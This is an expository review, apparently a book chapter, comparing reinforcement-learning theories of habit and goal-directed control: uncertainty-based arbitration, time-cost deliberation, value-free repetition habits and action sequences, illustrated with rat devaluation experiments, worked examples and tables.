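Uncertainty here means uncertainty about an action's true value. A controller that has learned that a lever delivers a reward exactly half the time is certain of the lever's value, even though it cannot predict whether the next press will be rewarded.

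A simplified version with invented numbers shows why training changes which controller decides. Let n be the number of recent experiences with an action and d the number of steps the planner must look ahead. Suppose that

model-free variance = 0.25/n

model-based variance = 0.05/n + 0.004d

The planner learns more from each experience, so its first term is smaller, but each step of planning adds some error. The agent also expects the world to change, so it gradually discounts old experience. Suppose this limits n to 40, or to 20 per action if the animal divides its time between two responses for two foods.

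| Action and training | n | d | Model-free variance | Model-based variance | Which decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing, moderate training | 10 | 2 | 0.0250 | 0.0130 | Model-based |
| Pressing, long training | 40 | 2 | 0.0063 | 0.0093 | Model-free |
| Entering the magazine, long training | 40 | 1 | 0.0063 | 0.0053 | Model-based |
| Pressing, long training, two responses | 20 | 2 | 0.0125 | 0.0105 | Model-based |

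Daw and colleagues got the same pattern from full simulations, with 250 runs for one response and 1,000 for two. The controllers started with equal uncertainty, and the model-based one had lower uncertainty early in training. With one response, the model-free controller later took over pressing but not magazine entry. With two responses, the model-based controller kept control of both actions.

The simulations explain three facts with one principle, but Daw and colleagues built them to reproduce known results and did not attempt a close numerical fit. The switch to habit also depends on the assumption that each planning step adds error. Without that error, the model-based controller would direct behavior in every row of the table.

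The evidence that actions close to the reward stay goal-directed is weaker than the evidence about training. Daw and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats' magazine entries remained sensitive to devaluation after extensive training, but the effect was significant only when the experimenters pooled intact rats with two groups that had brain lesions. An experiment by Balleine and colleagues, described by Drummond and Niv, gives clearer support. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain for food. When tested in extinction after eating their fill, they kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less. Drummond and Niv compare this to chess players, who rely on a general sense of good positions in the middle of a game and calculate every line near the end.

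Some animals need to taste a food in their new state before they work less for it. Daw and colleagues' theory also offers a new explanation for this, which is that tasting may make the model-based controller more certain and so allow it to take over. The usual explanation is that a rat trained while hungry has to eat the pellet when full to discover that it is now worth less. Daw and colleagues predict that rats with a damaged model-free controller would not need to taste the food first, whereas on the usual explanation they would.

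The simulations divide the task into separate trials, so they do not address the difference between ratio and interval schedules. Explaining that difference was the main success of the rate-correlation theory. The two-controller theory does better at explaining why rats become goal-directed again after overtraining, because the planner keeps the model it needs however long training lasts. It is less clear why an unfamiliar food in the home cage should restore goal-directed control, as it did in Bouton's laboratory, since the food gives neither controller any information about the lever.

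### Deliberating only when it is worth the time

In Daw and colleagues' theory, both controllers compute their estimates before every choice, even when the agent uses the stored one. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, object that extensive training would then not make an animal respond any faster. They also regard the planning error as an ad hoc way to represent several costs together.

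Their alternative makes time the cost. The agent consults its stored values first, and it plans only if planning is likely to improve its choice by more than the reward it would lose by waiting. Learning an action's exact value can improve a choice in only two ways: the action that looked best may turn out to be worse than the runner-up, or another action may turn out to be better than the apparent best. If the exact value is q, the gain from knowing it is

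- Q(a₂) − q, if the action is currently the best and q is below Q(a₂)
- q − Q(a₁), if the action is not the best and q is above Q(a₁)
- 0 in all other cases

where a₁ is the action with the highest stored value and a₂ is the runner-up. The agent doesn't know q yet, but the model-free controller keeps a range of plausible values for each action, as in Daw and colleagues' theory. The agent averages the gain over that range to get the value of perfect information, VPI, and deliberates about the action if

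VPI > R̄τ

where R̄ is the average reward per second and τ is the time that deliberation takes.

Suppose early in training the lever seems equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 1.5, and the chain is worth 0.8. If the lever is worth 0.5, knowing this lets the agent switch to the chain and gain 0.3. If it is worth 1.5, the agent gains nothing, because it would have pressed the lever anyway. The average gain from deliberating is therefore 0.15. If deliberation takes one second and the average reward is 0.04 per second, the agent gives up only 0.04 by deliberating, so it deliberates.

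After long training, the lever's plausible values might have narrowed to 0.9 and 1.1. Both exceed the chain's value of 0.8, so learning the lever's exact value could not change the choice, and the agent presses without deliberating. If the chain were instead worth 1, the same as the lever's average, learning the exact value would gain the agent 0.05 on average. This is more than the cost of deliberating, so the agent would continue.

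Keramati and colleagues simulated agents that pressed a lever and then entered a magazine for a reward of 1. Some agents had 40 rewarded trials and others had 240. The simulated devaluation changed the reward to −1 in the goal-directed controller but left the stored values unchanged. The agents were then tested in extinction. The results are averages over 3,000 runs.

When devaluation came after 40 trials, the agents still stood to gain more from deliberating than they lost through the delay. Their probability of pressing dropped at once to 50%, the same as for the alternative action. In the longer condition, agents had stopped deliberating after nearly 100 trials, and devaluation after 240 trials caused no sharp change in pressing. As the test continued without rewards, R̄ fell towards zero, so the agents lost little by waiting. The stored values of the two actions also drew closer together,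 which made exact information more useful. Eventually the agents began to deliberate again and their choices adjusted. The theory predicts that a habit will last for only part of a long extinction test, and that responses will slow down when the habit ends.

Evidence from outside devaluation experiments supports the idea that habits save time. Rats in a T-shaped maze often pause at the junction and look from one arm to the other, and they do this much less after extensive training. In a human study by Pessiglione and colleagues, people learned when to touch a screen and when not to. They took less time to begin a response as they learned the rule, and more when the rule was reversed. The time they spent making the movement did not change, which suggests that they had been deliberating rather than just moving hesitantly. Reaction times also rise with the number of alternatives until people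 are well practised. Keramati and colleagues' simulations reproduced this pattern, although the rise was linear in the simulations and is logarithmic in people.

Keramati and colleagues compared what three theories predict after long training:

| Responses available | Dickinson | Daw and colleagues | Keramati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | Habitual | Habitual | Habitual |
| Two, for the same outcome | Habitual | Either | Goal-directed |
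| Two, for different outcomes of equal value | Goal-directed | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |
| Two, for outcomes of clearly different value | Habitual | Goal-directed | Habitual |

The theories agree on the cases for which there was evidence in 2011. As far as Keramati and colleagues knew, nobody had tested two responses for one outcome, or clearly unequal values. The lever and chain belong in the last row if the gap between 1 and 0.8 is large enough. In that case, Keramati and colleagues' theory predicts that a well-trained rat would keep pressing the lever for devalued pellets, whereas Daw and colleagues' theory predicts that it would switch to the chain.

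The time-cost theory assumes that the planner has perfect information, which is false when an agent starts an unfamiliar task, and its arbitration rule ignores how much the planner knows. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that the theory cannot explain how telling someone that the situation has changed lets them override a habit. They propose a test in which a rat first learns, through moderate training, to find food in one arm of a maze. The experimenter then places the rat directly in that arm a few times, with food arriving at random or not at all. This should make the planner less certain but leave the stored values for the junction unchanged. If the rat then switched to turning the same way out of habit, wherever it started, the result would show that their rule is wrong and support one that includes the planner's uncertainty.

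Planning takes mental effort as well as time. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, propose that the brain tracks how much reward each controller earns in a task and subtracts an amount for the mental effort of planning. They cite experiments in which people avoided mentally demanding tasks but accepted them for enough money.

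### Separate controllers and shared signals

Daw and colleagues linked stored values to the dorsolateral striatum and its dopamine supply, and planning to a network around the prefrontal cortex. If these two controllers were strictly separate, prediction errors in the dorsolateral striatum should reflect only experienced rewards and stored values. Collins and Cockburn point out in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* (2020) that signals recorded from the human striatum also contain information from a model of the task. Recordings of dopamine activity have given similar results.

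This overlap could undermine the explanation of devaluation. Suppose a rat away from the lever used its model to imagine pressing and then learned from the imagined result. With α = 0.1, thirty imagined presses for a worthless pellet would reduce the stored value from 0.995 to 0.04. The rat would then pass the devaluation test even though it chose using only stored values. Computer scientists have designed agents that learn this way, and Collins and Cockburn note that some researchers have suggested brains do something similar between trials or during sleep. A stored value therefore produces a habit only if the agent has not first used its model to update that value.

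Daw and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They described strict separation as a simplification, noted that the brain areas involved are closely connected, and said that dopamine's role in planning was unresolved. They also suggested that a planner might look a few steps ahead and use stored values for later steps. The planner in Keramati and colleagues' simulations does this after three steps. Kool and colleagues give everyday examples of habit and planning working together, such as a habit of checking traffic reports that helps a driver plan a route home.

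These replies preserve the distinction between storing a value and computing one, but they complicate arbitration. Errors in stored values also affect a planner that uses them, so the two variances are no longer independent measures of which controller to trust.

### Several processes under two names

Collins and Cockburn object more broadly that "model-based" and "model-free" each cover several processes. To plan, an agent must identify its goal, find a path to it in the model, and act on the result. If any of these steps fails, the agent will seem insensitive to devaluation, and a researcher who considers only two controllers will attribute its behavior to the model-free one. *Hierarchical Action Control* urges similar caution about lesions that make rats insensitive to devaluation. The damage may have impaired the rats' ability to retrieve what they knew or to act on it, so researchers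 need separate evidence that habitual control has increased.

Behavior classed as model-free can come from equally varied processes. With a learning rate of 1, the update rule reduces to Q ← r, so the agent remembers only the last reward. A person who repeats whatever worked last time and switches after a failure fits this rule well, but may be relying on working memory. Collins and Cockburn doubt that a single dopamine-based mechanism produces both such rapid learning and the slow learning typical of many animals. Conversely, a model-free learner can adapt quickly enough to be mistaken for a planner if it treats different contexts as different states or uses a successor representation, a stored table of which states tend to follow which.

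Both controllers may share other components. An animal has to convert the taste of a pellet into a value before it can store that value or plan with it, and it has to recognise its situation. Neither method of calculating values specifies how the agent should choose between actions.

Experiments that interfere with planning give the best evidence that the distinction between model-based and model-free control corresponds to something in the brain. Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) disrupted the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex in volunteers and found that their choices became predominantly model-free (*Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*). Disrupting the left side impaired model-based choice only in people with low working-memory capacity. Kool and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had to remember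 numbers while choosing showed almost no model-based control. Daw and colleagues had predicted in 2005 that demanding mental tasks would discourage planning.

Collins and Cockburn would regard these results as only weakly informative about a model-based system, because interfering with any component of planning, including working memory, would have the same effect. Their criticism is mainly about mechanisms in the brain. They accept the two families of algorithms as a high-level description of what information an agent uses, which they think may be enough for research in fields such as artificial intelligence or education. Defenders of the theory also allow for other methods. Drummond and Niv suggest that an animal with little experience of a task might instead recall a past episode and repeat what it did.

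The link between model-free learning and habit is harder to defend. Kool and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Gillan and colleagues as evidence that the two-step task, which estimates how far people use a model when they choose, can account for insensitivity to devaluation. Collins and Cockburn cite the same study for the narrower conclusion that people who use a model more tend to be more goal-directed in devaluation tests. However, researchers have struggled to show that people whose choices look more model-free have stronger habits. Experimenters also find it hard to produce robust habits in people, which would be surprising if habits came from the model-free learning they routinely measure in the laboratory.

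## Habits as repetition without value

Model-free choices and habits are only weakly linked in people, which leaves room for a theory in which habits contain no values. *Habits without Values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) proposes that taking an action in a situation strengthens an animal's habit of repeating it there, whether or not a reward follows. A separate goal-directed controller keeps track of rewards.

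### A running record of choices

Each time the agent acts in a state s, the habit strength H of every action available there changes:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α_H [x(a) − H(s, a)]

Here x(a) is 1 for the action the agent has just taken and 0 for every other action, and α_H is the learning rate for habits. The rule has the same form as the one for stored values, with x in place of the reward. Pauli, Cockburn and colleagues (2018), in *Computational approaches to habits in a model-free world*, class this as Hebbian learning, in which a connection grows stronger when the things it connects, here the situation and the response, are active together.

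If the lever and the chain both start with a habit strength of 0.5, the two strengths always add up to 1, because whatever one gains the other loses. Over many trials, each strength settles near the proportion of trials on which the animal takes that action. A rat that presses the lever 73% of the time develops a habit strength of about 0.73 for pressing, however many pellets it has earned. Habit strength is therefore policy-specific only in that it depends on which actions the policy chose, regardless of their outcomes.

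The slow learning rate of habit strength explains why overtraining matters. A stored value updated at a learning rate of 0.1 has almost stopped changing after 50 rewarded presses. With α_H = 0.01, the habit strength of pressing rises from 0.5 to 0.70 after 50 presses in a row and to 0.98 after 300. As Pauli and colleagues point out, repetition can keep strengthening a habit after rewards have stopped producing prediction errors.

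### From the goal-directed controller to the habit

The goal-directed controller computes values from past rewards and from knowledge of the task. For the lever and the chain, the value Q(a) is just the expected present worth of the outcome. The agent then scores each action by a weighted combination of the two controllers and chooses by softmax:

V(a) = wH(a) + (1 − w)Q(a)

where w is the weight on habit.

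The habit controller learns from every action the animal takes, including those the goal-directed controller selected. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, describe this as behaviour being "passed on" from one system to the other. Suppose a rat values the lever at 1 and the chain at 0.8. With β = 5, as before, it presses the lever 73% of the time based on those values alone, and the habit strength of pressing climbs towards 0.73. If habit now gets half the weight, the chance of a press rises to 84%. That raises the habit strength further, and the process settles when the rat is pressing about 94% of the time, even though the lever's value has not changed.

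Repetition can sustain the routine without the goal-directed controller. When habit has all the weight, a rat whose habit strength for pressing is 0.7 presses on 88% of trials, often enough to strengthen the habit further. This depends on β, which sets how strongly habit strength affects choice. With β = 1.5, the same rat presses on only 65% of trials, so the habit fades until the rat chooses the two actions equally often. With two actions, a habit can sustain itself only if β is greater than 2.

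The weight w also changes with experience. In a 2016 version of the model, habit gains weight as habits strengthen, and the goal-directed controller regains weight when the agent's reward rate diverges from the rate associated with goal-directed choice. Pauli and colleagues summarise this rule as depending on how far the reward rate departs from the expected one. Habits can therefore continue to control behaviour when the agent earns rewards at about the expected rate.

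### When the rewards change

The chapter by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues illustrates this with a simulated reversal. Action A is rewarded with probability 0.5 and action B is never rewarded. After 1,000 trials, the probabilities swap.

Before the swap, the goal-directed controller learns to prefer A, the agent chooses A more often, and the habit for A grows and takes over much of the control. Soon after the swap, the goal-directed controller learns that B is now better, but the habit still favours A. The habit's preference can change only once the agent has been choosing B consistently, which happens long after the swap. In the meantime, the two reward rates have diverged, which returns weight to the goal-directed controller and lets it choose B often enough to build a new habit.

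With the learning rates above, 0.1 for values and 0.01 for habits, values change much faster than habits. On average, the value of B overtakes the value of A after about seven tries of each action. If the habit strength of A is 0.95 at the swap, the agent has to choose B 64 times in a row before the habit strength of B exceeds that of A.

Outcome devaluation produces a similar conflict, except that the goal-directed controller needs no new trials to change its preference. In this example, the pellet's value falls from 1 to 0, and the habit strengths are 0.9 for the lever and 0.1 for the chain, again with β = 5. The table shows the rat's chance of pressing the lever.

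| Weight on habit | Chance of pressing before devaluation | Chance of pressing after devaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 83% | 8% |
| 0.7 | 96% | 83% |

The goal-directed controller makes the same correct calculation in both rows. In the second, it has too little weight to change what the rat usually does, but it still causes the drop from 96% to 83%. The model therefore allows for the partial effects of devaluation that experimenters often find.

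Contingency degradation favours the repetition account more clearly. The rule for habit strength does not include free pellets, so a well-established habit should survive them, and Miller and colleagues report that it does in their simulations. Pauli and colleagues explain that if free rewards also follow other behaviours, such as grooming, the values of those behaviours rise and a model-free learner should shift towards them. Habitual animals do not make this shift. Model-free learning also makes the wrong prediction for omission training, in which the animal gets a reward only by withholding the response. Each unrewarded press produces a negative prediction error, so pressing should collapse quickly, whereas real habits are more resilient.

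These failures do not rule out stored values, because Pauli and colleagues describe two ways to repair the model-free account while keeping its reliance on reward. An animal might learn values faster than it unlearns them, or its learning rate might fall after long experience of stable contingencies. Either would make a stored value slow to respond when the contingency changes. Pauli and colleagues also suggest combining the two theories, so that prediction errors adjust the speed of Hebbian learning.

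Miller and colleagues report that the model also reproduces the effect of reinforcement schedules on how quickly habits form. If repetition alone determined this, habits would form more readily on ratio schedules, because rats press faster on them, but they form more readily on interval schedules. The effect must therefore come from how the model divides control between its two controllers. An arbitration rule would produce this effect if it favoured the goal-directed controller when faster pressing earns much more reward, as on a ratio schedule.

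A finding from Bouton's laboratory is harder for the theory to explain. Rats formed a habit when they could earn a pellet in every tone, but not when they could earn one in only half the tones. The rats with fewer rewarded tones presumably pressed at least as often, since many of their presses went unrewarded. If repetition were enough to form a habit, theirs should have been at least as strong. Miller and colleagues could again appeal to arbitration, but they would need a rule that gives the goal-directed controller more weight when reward is less predictable.

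The theory more easily explains training with two responses. A rat that divides its time equally between two levers has a habit strength of about 0.5 for each, however long training lasts, so neither habit becomes dominant. This fits Kosaki and Dickinson's experiment, in which rats with a choice of levers stayed goal-directed. It fits less well with Bar Or and Klavir's overtrained mice, which stopped adapting even with two levers and two rewards. The mice might have learned separate habits for different situations, such as pulling away from one lever and going to the other, but the theory would have to specify which situations count as states.

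Miller and colleagues also count perseveration as evidence for their model. People and animals who choose repeatedly between the same options tend to repeat their recent choices, whether or not those choices were rewarded. A learner guided only by rewards should become less likely to repeat a choice that went unrewarded. In most theories of learning, perseveration is a nuisance that researchers have to allow for when they estimate values, but in this model it comes from the same mechanism that produces habits.

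All these results come from simulations, as The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) notes. They show that repetition, together with a suitable goal-directed controller, could produce the known effects. Later experiments have tested the idea on people. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) found that choosing a response more often in training strengthened the habit at test.

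### Pressing for nothing

The two accounts of habit differ most sharply in what happens when a lever press goes unrewarded. Suppose one rat has a stored value of 0.995 for pressing, another has a habit strength of 0.9, and both press repeatedly without getting a pellet. The learning rates are again 0.1 for the value and 0.01 for the habit.

| Unrewarded presses | Stored value | Habit strength |
|---|---|---|
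| 0 | 0.995 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.725 | 0.903 |
| 10 | 0.347 | 0.910 |
| 30 | 0.042 | 0.926 |

Each disappointing press weakens the first rat's reason to press again. It slightly strengthens the second rat's.

Rats stop pressing a lever in extinction, when pressing no longer produces a reward. If habits are value-free, the goal-directed controller has to stop the habit. It learns that the reward is gone and, if it has enough weight, gets the rat to do something else. The habit weakens only after that. A rat with a strong habit and no working goal-directed controller should therefore keep pressing almost indefinitely. If habits store values, the same rat should stop at about the usual rate.

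The two accounts also imply different ways to break a habit. If a habit is a stored value, a person who experiences the action's poor results often enough will lose it. If a habit is a record of repetition, poor results matter only because they may prompt the person to do something else, which weakens the habit. As Amitai Shenhav told The Brown Daily Herald, a basic implication of the repetition theory is that repeating an action leads you to do it more.

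### The law of exercise and direct cuing

Thorndike's law of exercise holds that merely performing a response in a situation makes the response more likely there in future. *Theory-Based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction* (Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, 2021) traces the value-free view of habits to this law. The stimulus–response system in Dickinson's theory instead follows Thorndike's law of effect. Both laws explain why a habit survives devaluation, but only the law of effect requires reward to build the habit.

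Social psychologists reached a similar view of how habits operate by studying everyday behaviour. In *A new look at habits and the habit-goal interface*, Wood and Neal (2007) argue that people gradually learn to associate their responses with the contexts in which they perform them, such as a physical setting or a preceding action. Once the habit has formed, perceiving the context triggers the response without an intervening goal. Neal, Wood and a co-author call one such mechanism direct cuing. They think it helps explain how people can begin a habitual action without intending to and complete it with little conscious control.

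Direct cuing describes how a habit is triggered, but not what strengthened the association. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, a later statement of the same view, describes habits as behaviours that were "frequently rewarded in the past". Miller and colleagues agree that contexts trigger habits directly, but make the stronger claim that the habit itself never needed the reward. In their theory, the reward matters because it leads a goal-directed person to repeat the behaviour.

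Their model also has a predecessor in work on automaticity, the ability to perform a practised task with little thought. In a 2007 model by Ashby, Ennis and Spiering, learning from reward selects the correct response at first. Each repetition also strengthens a more direct connection between the stimulus and the response through Hebbian learning, until this connection can produce the response by itself. Pauli and colleagues cite evidence that fits such a transfer, since habits seem eventually to depend on the cortex and no longer on the striatum or dopamine.

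An agent can also acquire a value-free habit by learning to predict its own behaviour. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe a simulation by Friston and colleagues (2016) of an agent in a T-shaped maze. The agent starts at the centre and does not know which arm holds the reward, but a cue at the foot of the maze shows which one does. At first it visits the cue before choosing an arm. Around trial 18, it is confident enough that the reward stays in one place to start going straight there. Meanwhile, it learns which moves it usually makes from each position. Once these expectations are firm enough, they can guide its behaviour without a model of the maze or any notion of value, and the resulting habits are insensitive to devaluation.

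Zhang and colleagues compared four models of habit based on repetition. In all of them, habit strength grows quickly at first, then levels off, and decays when the person stops performing the behaviour. For their own work they chose a rule with separate rates for growth and decay:

H ← H − dH + g(1 − H)xc

where x is 1 if the person performs the behaviour, c is 1 if the cue is present, g is the rate of growth and d is the rate of decay. If a person performs the behaviour every time, habit strength levels off at g/(g + d), which is 0.8 when g is 0.2 and d is 0.05. Zhang and colleagues preferred this rule because people's reported habits grow faster than they decay. Miller and colleagues' rule uses one rate for both.

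Two studies tested the rule on toothbrushing. In one, 40 students and young workers who usually brushed once a day tried to brush twice. In the other, 79 adults tried to improve their brushing routine. Sensors on the toothbrushes recorded about three weeks of behaviour. Habit strength computed from these records predicted future brushing better than the participants' own reports of their habits did. In the larger study, it also did better than a simple measure of how often they had brushed before. This makes the rule useful for prediction, but the studies did not separate repetition from reward. Someone who brushes regularly may also enjoy having clean teeth, and a value learned from that experience would grow over the same weeks.

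These participants were in their own bathrooms. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026), which simulates people's daily behaviour in three-dimensional environments, argues that most research on habits instead uses constrained tasks and neglects how contexts trigger habits in realistic settings.

### Two kinds of reinforcement learning on one side

If habits contain no values, model-free learning cannot be classed as habit, so Miller, Ludvig and colleagues group it with model-based learning. Both methods estimate future reward and choose actions accordingly, and the chapter therefore treats them as two ways of implementing goal-directed control, with a continuum between them. The main division in this account is between control that uses values and control that repeats past actions.

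Their case rests partly on evidence from the brain. Lesions and temporary inactivation separate habitual from goal-directed behaviour fairly cleanly, as in the experiments on the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum. But signals associated with model-free and model-based learning largely overlap, mainly in regions that goal-directed behaviour depends on. The chapter acknowledges that some studies have found more separation. Overlap is also weaker evidence than it may appear, because two methods of calculating value could use the same region and still differ in what they store.

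Miller and colleagues use "goal-directed" more loosely than Dickinson did. A rat that presses a lever because of an old stored value does not meet his criteria, but they would call its behaviour goal-directed because it follows an expectation of reward. On their scheme, a rat can therefore fail a devaluation test without having a habit. To find out which controller is responsible, an experimenter has to check whether unrewarded repetition weakens the response or maintains it.

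### Would such a learner entrench its mistakes?

A controller that strengthens whatever the animal does will strengthen errors as readily as successes, which looks like a poor design. A rat that happened to start with the worse of two levers could form a habit of pressing it, and its habit controller would not correct this however little reward followed.

Repetition mostly strengthens good actions, partly because the goal-directed controller has most of the weight early in training and tends to choose rewarded actions. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* treats it as beyond doubt that habits originate in behaviour that serves an organism's goals, though theorists disagree about what happens later. A low learning rate also limits the effect of mistakes. With α_H = 0.01, ten mistaken presses in a row raise the habit strength of pressing only from 0.5 to 0.55.

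Miller and colleagues rely on arbitration to handle the remaining case, actions that were right when the animal learned them but are wrong now. The University of Warwick's press statement *Train the brain* (2019) summarizes their position that habits are a product of previous actions, but that the desire for the best outcome can supplant them in certain situations. In the simulated reversal, the agent persists with the wrong action for a while, but poor rewards return weight to the goal-directed controller, and the agent eventually forms a better habit.

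This answer is adequate as long as the goal-directed controller works and arbitration detects the problem in time. It also loses some of the advantage of habits, because the goal-directed controller must keep learning even while the habit controls behavior. Otherwise the agent has no current estimate of what it could earn by acting differently, and can't tell that the habit is earning too little. Pauli and colleagues similarly criticize arbitration models in general because evaluating each controller's performance and predictions takes considerable computation. Unlike a value-free habit, a controller based on stored values can at least correct its own errors from experience.

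Entrenched mistakes may be less of an objection if people and animals make them. The Warwick statement suggests that the theory could help researchers understand obsessive compulsive disorder and tic disorders, in which people repeat behaviours. The theory predicts that someone with a weakened goal-directed controller could become stuck in a pointless routine. But a simulation cannot establish that these disorders arise this way, and a fault in goal-directed control would also make a person rely more on stored values.

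## Habits as whole action sequences

In the accounts so far, habits have their own controller, which competes with planning to select each response. Dezfouli and Balleine, in *Habits, action sequences and reinforcement learning* (2012), proposed that planning alone can explain habits. With practice, an animal joins single actions into a sequence, and its goal-directed system selects the sequence as one unit. Each action then triggers the next, and the animal doesn't check where it is or what it has obtained until the sequence ends.

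Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, give the example of someone choosing between two restaurants. She compares them and picks the one across the road, which starts a practised routine of walking to the crossing, looking left and crossing. Her next real decision is what to order. A theory with two competing controllers would need an arbitration rule to determine which one was in control at every step.

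Part of the case for treating habits as action sequences is that stored-value accounts have difficulty explaining the results of omission training. Dezfouli and Balleine trained 32 rats to press for sucrose, half of them for 120 deliveries and half for 360. Sucrose then arrived free every 10 seconds, but for some rats each press delayed it by 10 seconds. Of these, the moderately trained rats learned to press less, while the overtrained rats pressed as much as controls whose presses had no effect on its delivery.

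In research on skilled movement, people and animals that press buttons in response to a repeating series of cues get faster with practice, and eventually they often press before the next cue appears. Matsumoto and colleagues trained a monkey to press three lit buttons in a fixed order and then moved the third light. The monkey still pressed the old third button for a trial or two.

### When a sequence forms

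Performing two actions as a single sequence saves time, but the agent may miss a signal that comes between them. Suppose pressing a lever produces either a light or a tone, equally often. If both mean that food is in the magazine, the rat loses nothing by going straight there. If the tone means that another action would earn two drops of juice and the magazine only one, going straight to the magazine earns half a drop less on average than checking the signal first.

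In general, the expected loss L from following action a with action b, without checking the state in between, is

L(s, a, b) = Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) [maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s′, b)]

The bracket is the gap between the best action in the next state and the action already fixed. The sequence forms if

R̄τ > L

where R̄ is the average reward per second and τ is now the time saved by not deliberating. Keramati and colleagues used the same product as the cost of stopping to think.

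Suppose the agent saves 0.5 seconds by not checking and earns 0.2 rewards per second. The saved time is worth 0.1 rewards. If not checking carries a 5% chance of losing one reward, the expected loss is 0.05 rewards, so the sequence forms. If the agent earned only 0.08 rewards per second, the saved time would be worth 0.04 rewards, and the agent would do better to keep checking.

Working out L for every pair of actions would use up the time that sequences are meant to save, so Dezfouli and Balleine's agent estimates L from prediction errors. If the second action is the best one 95% of the time and loses a reward the other 5%, its prediction errors average −0.05. The theory therefore keeps the dopamine signal from the stored-value account but uses it for a different purpose. In the simulations, the agent starts with a high estimate of the loss and lowers it slowly, so sequences form only in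 familiar tasks.

Once the sequence is running unchecked, the agent no longer computes prediction errors inside it, so its estimate of L stops changing, but it keeps updating its estimate of R̄. The sequence can therefore persist after the conditions that justified it no longer hold, as long as rewards keep coming at about the old rate. In the example, the sequence would break up when the rate fell below 0.1 rewards per second.

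### How a planner comes to ignore the pellet

A rat working for pellets presses the lever, goes to the food magazine, eats, and returns to the lever. After long training, the magazine visit and the next press become a single sequence, with the pellet eaten between them. The planner evaluates the sequence by the total reward it has brought. Devaluing the pellet away from the lever does not change that total, so the planner keeps choosing the sequence and the rat keeps pressing.

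In simulations, agents that had made 3,000 choices pressed less as soon as the reward lost its value. Agents that had made 9,000 kept pressing until the lack of reward during the test broke up the sequence.

The total for a sequence resembles a stored value because both are single numbers with no record of their parts. Dezfouli and Balleine accept that an agent might learn the total by a model-free method. But unlike an agent that relies on stored values, the planner still takes account of the outcome at the end of the sequence, and overlooks only outcomes inside it. In an experiment by Ostlund and colleagues (2009), rats performed two responses in one order for one food and in the reverse order for another. After one food was devalued, the rats less often performed the sequence that led to it, even in extinction.

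In *Habits as action sequences*, Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014) distinguish two kinds of error that an agent can make if its habits are whole action sequences. In a planning mistake, the agent picks a sequence whose value is out of date. In a slip, the agent continues a sequence after there is evidence that it should stop. For example, a monkey keeps pressing buttons after the reward has arrived, or a person who means to take off only their shoes also takes off their socks. A learner that stores a value for each action would make planning mistakes, but the theory of stored values doesn't predict slips.

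In this account, changes in contingency affect pressing through the reward rate, R̄. When pressing delays the reward, R̄ falls, and in the simulations the overtrained agent eventually stops. If pellets come without pressing, R̄ stays level and the agent should keep pressing indefinitely. This strong prediction is hard to test because free food tends to suppress pressing for other reasons.

The sequence account also offers a simple explanation for why rats trained with two levers tend to stay goal-directed. After a visit to the magazine, the rat sometimes presses the left lever next and sometimes the right, so no fixed sequence forms and the rat still takes the pellet into account when it chooses. On this account, Bar Or and Klavir's mice, which became insensitive with two levers, must have settled into a regular order.

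### Ten minutes without reward

Dezfouli and Balleine's rule predicts that habitual behavior should become goal-directed again during a long extinction test. Without rewards, the average reward rate R̄ drops, so saving time is worth less and the sequence should break up into separate actions. The planner can then evaluate the press on its own and take the devalued outcome into account.

Dezfouli and colleagues tested this in 20 rats that pressed a lever for sucrose solution. Training began with a reward for every press and moved to random-interval schedules of 15, 30 and finally 60 seconds, giving each rat about 450 rewards. Over the next three days all the rats drank sucrose freely. Half then received lithium chloride, which made them ill, and half received harmless saline. The day after, the experimenters counted presses for 10 minutes without delivering any sucrose.

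| Part of the test | Difference between devalued and non-devalued groups |
|---|---|
| First 5 minutes | None detected (p = 0.91) |
| Last 5 minutes | Devalued group pressed less (p = 0.016) |

The change between the two halves was itself significant (p = 0.026). This matters because, with ten rats in each group, a null result in the first half would be weak evidence on its own. The pattern also differs from the usual one, in which the gap between groups is widest early in the test.

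A stored value alone can't explain the result, but theories with two controllers can if control returns to planning when rewards stop, as it does in the theories of Keramati and colleagues and of Miller and colleagues. Dezfouli and colleagues add that the absence of sucrose may have acted as a change of context, or as a sign that the environment had become unstable. The experiment is good evidence that goal-directed control can return within minutes, but it did not measure whether magazine visits and presses had ever joined into a sequence, or whether they had separated.

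### Sequences that look like stored values

The evidence for habitual action sequences in people comes mainly from the two-step task. A first choice usually leads to one of two screens but sometimes to the other, and a second choice on that screen earns the reward. Dezfouli and Balleine gave 15 people 270 trials of a version that used slot machines as the screens and the same two keys at both stages.

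Suppose someone presses left, reaches the machine that left rarely leads to, then presses right and wins. A planner choosing one action at a time should start the next trial by pressing right, which usually leads to the winning machine. A model-free learner should press left again, and researchers had taken such repeats as a sign of model-free learning. But a planner that has learned that the sequence "left, then right" wins money would also press left.

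The second press helps distinguish these explanations. After a win, people who repeated their first press also tended to repeat their second, even when they had landed on the other machine and the earlier win gave them no reason to. Those who changed their first press showed no such tendency. People were also quicker when they completed the old sequence than when they departed from it. A statistical comparison gave a 0.99 probability that models with sequences described more people than models with two competing controllers did. Dezfouli and Balleine concluded that the data could be explained without model-free learning, though they hadn't ruled it out.

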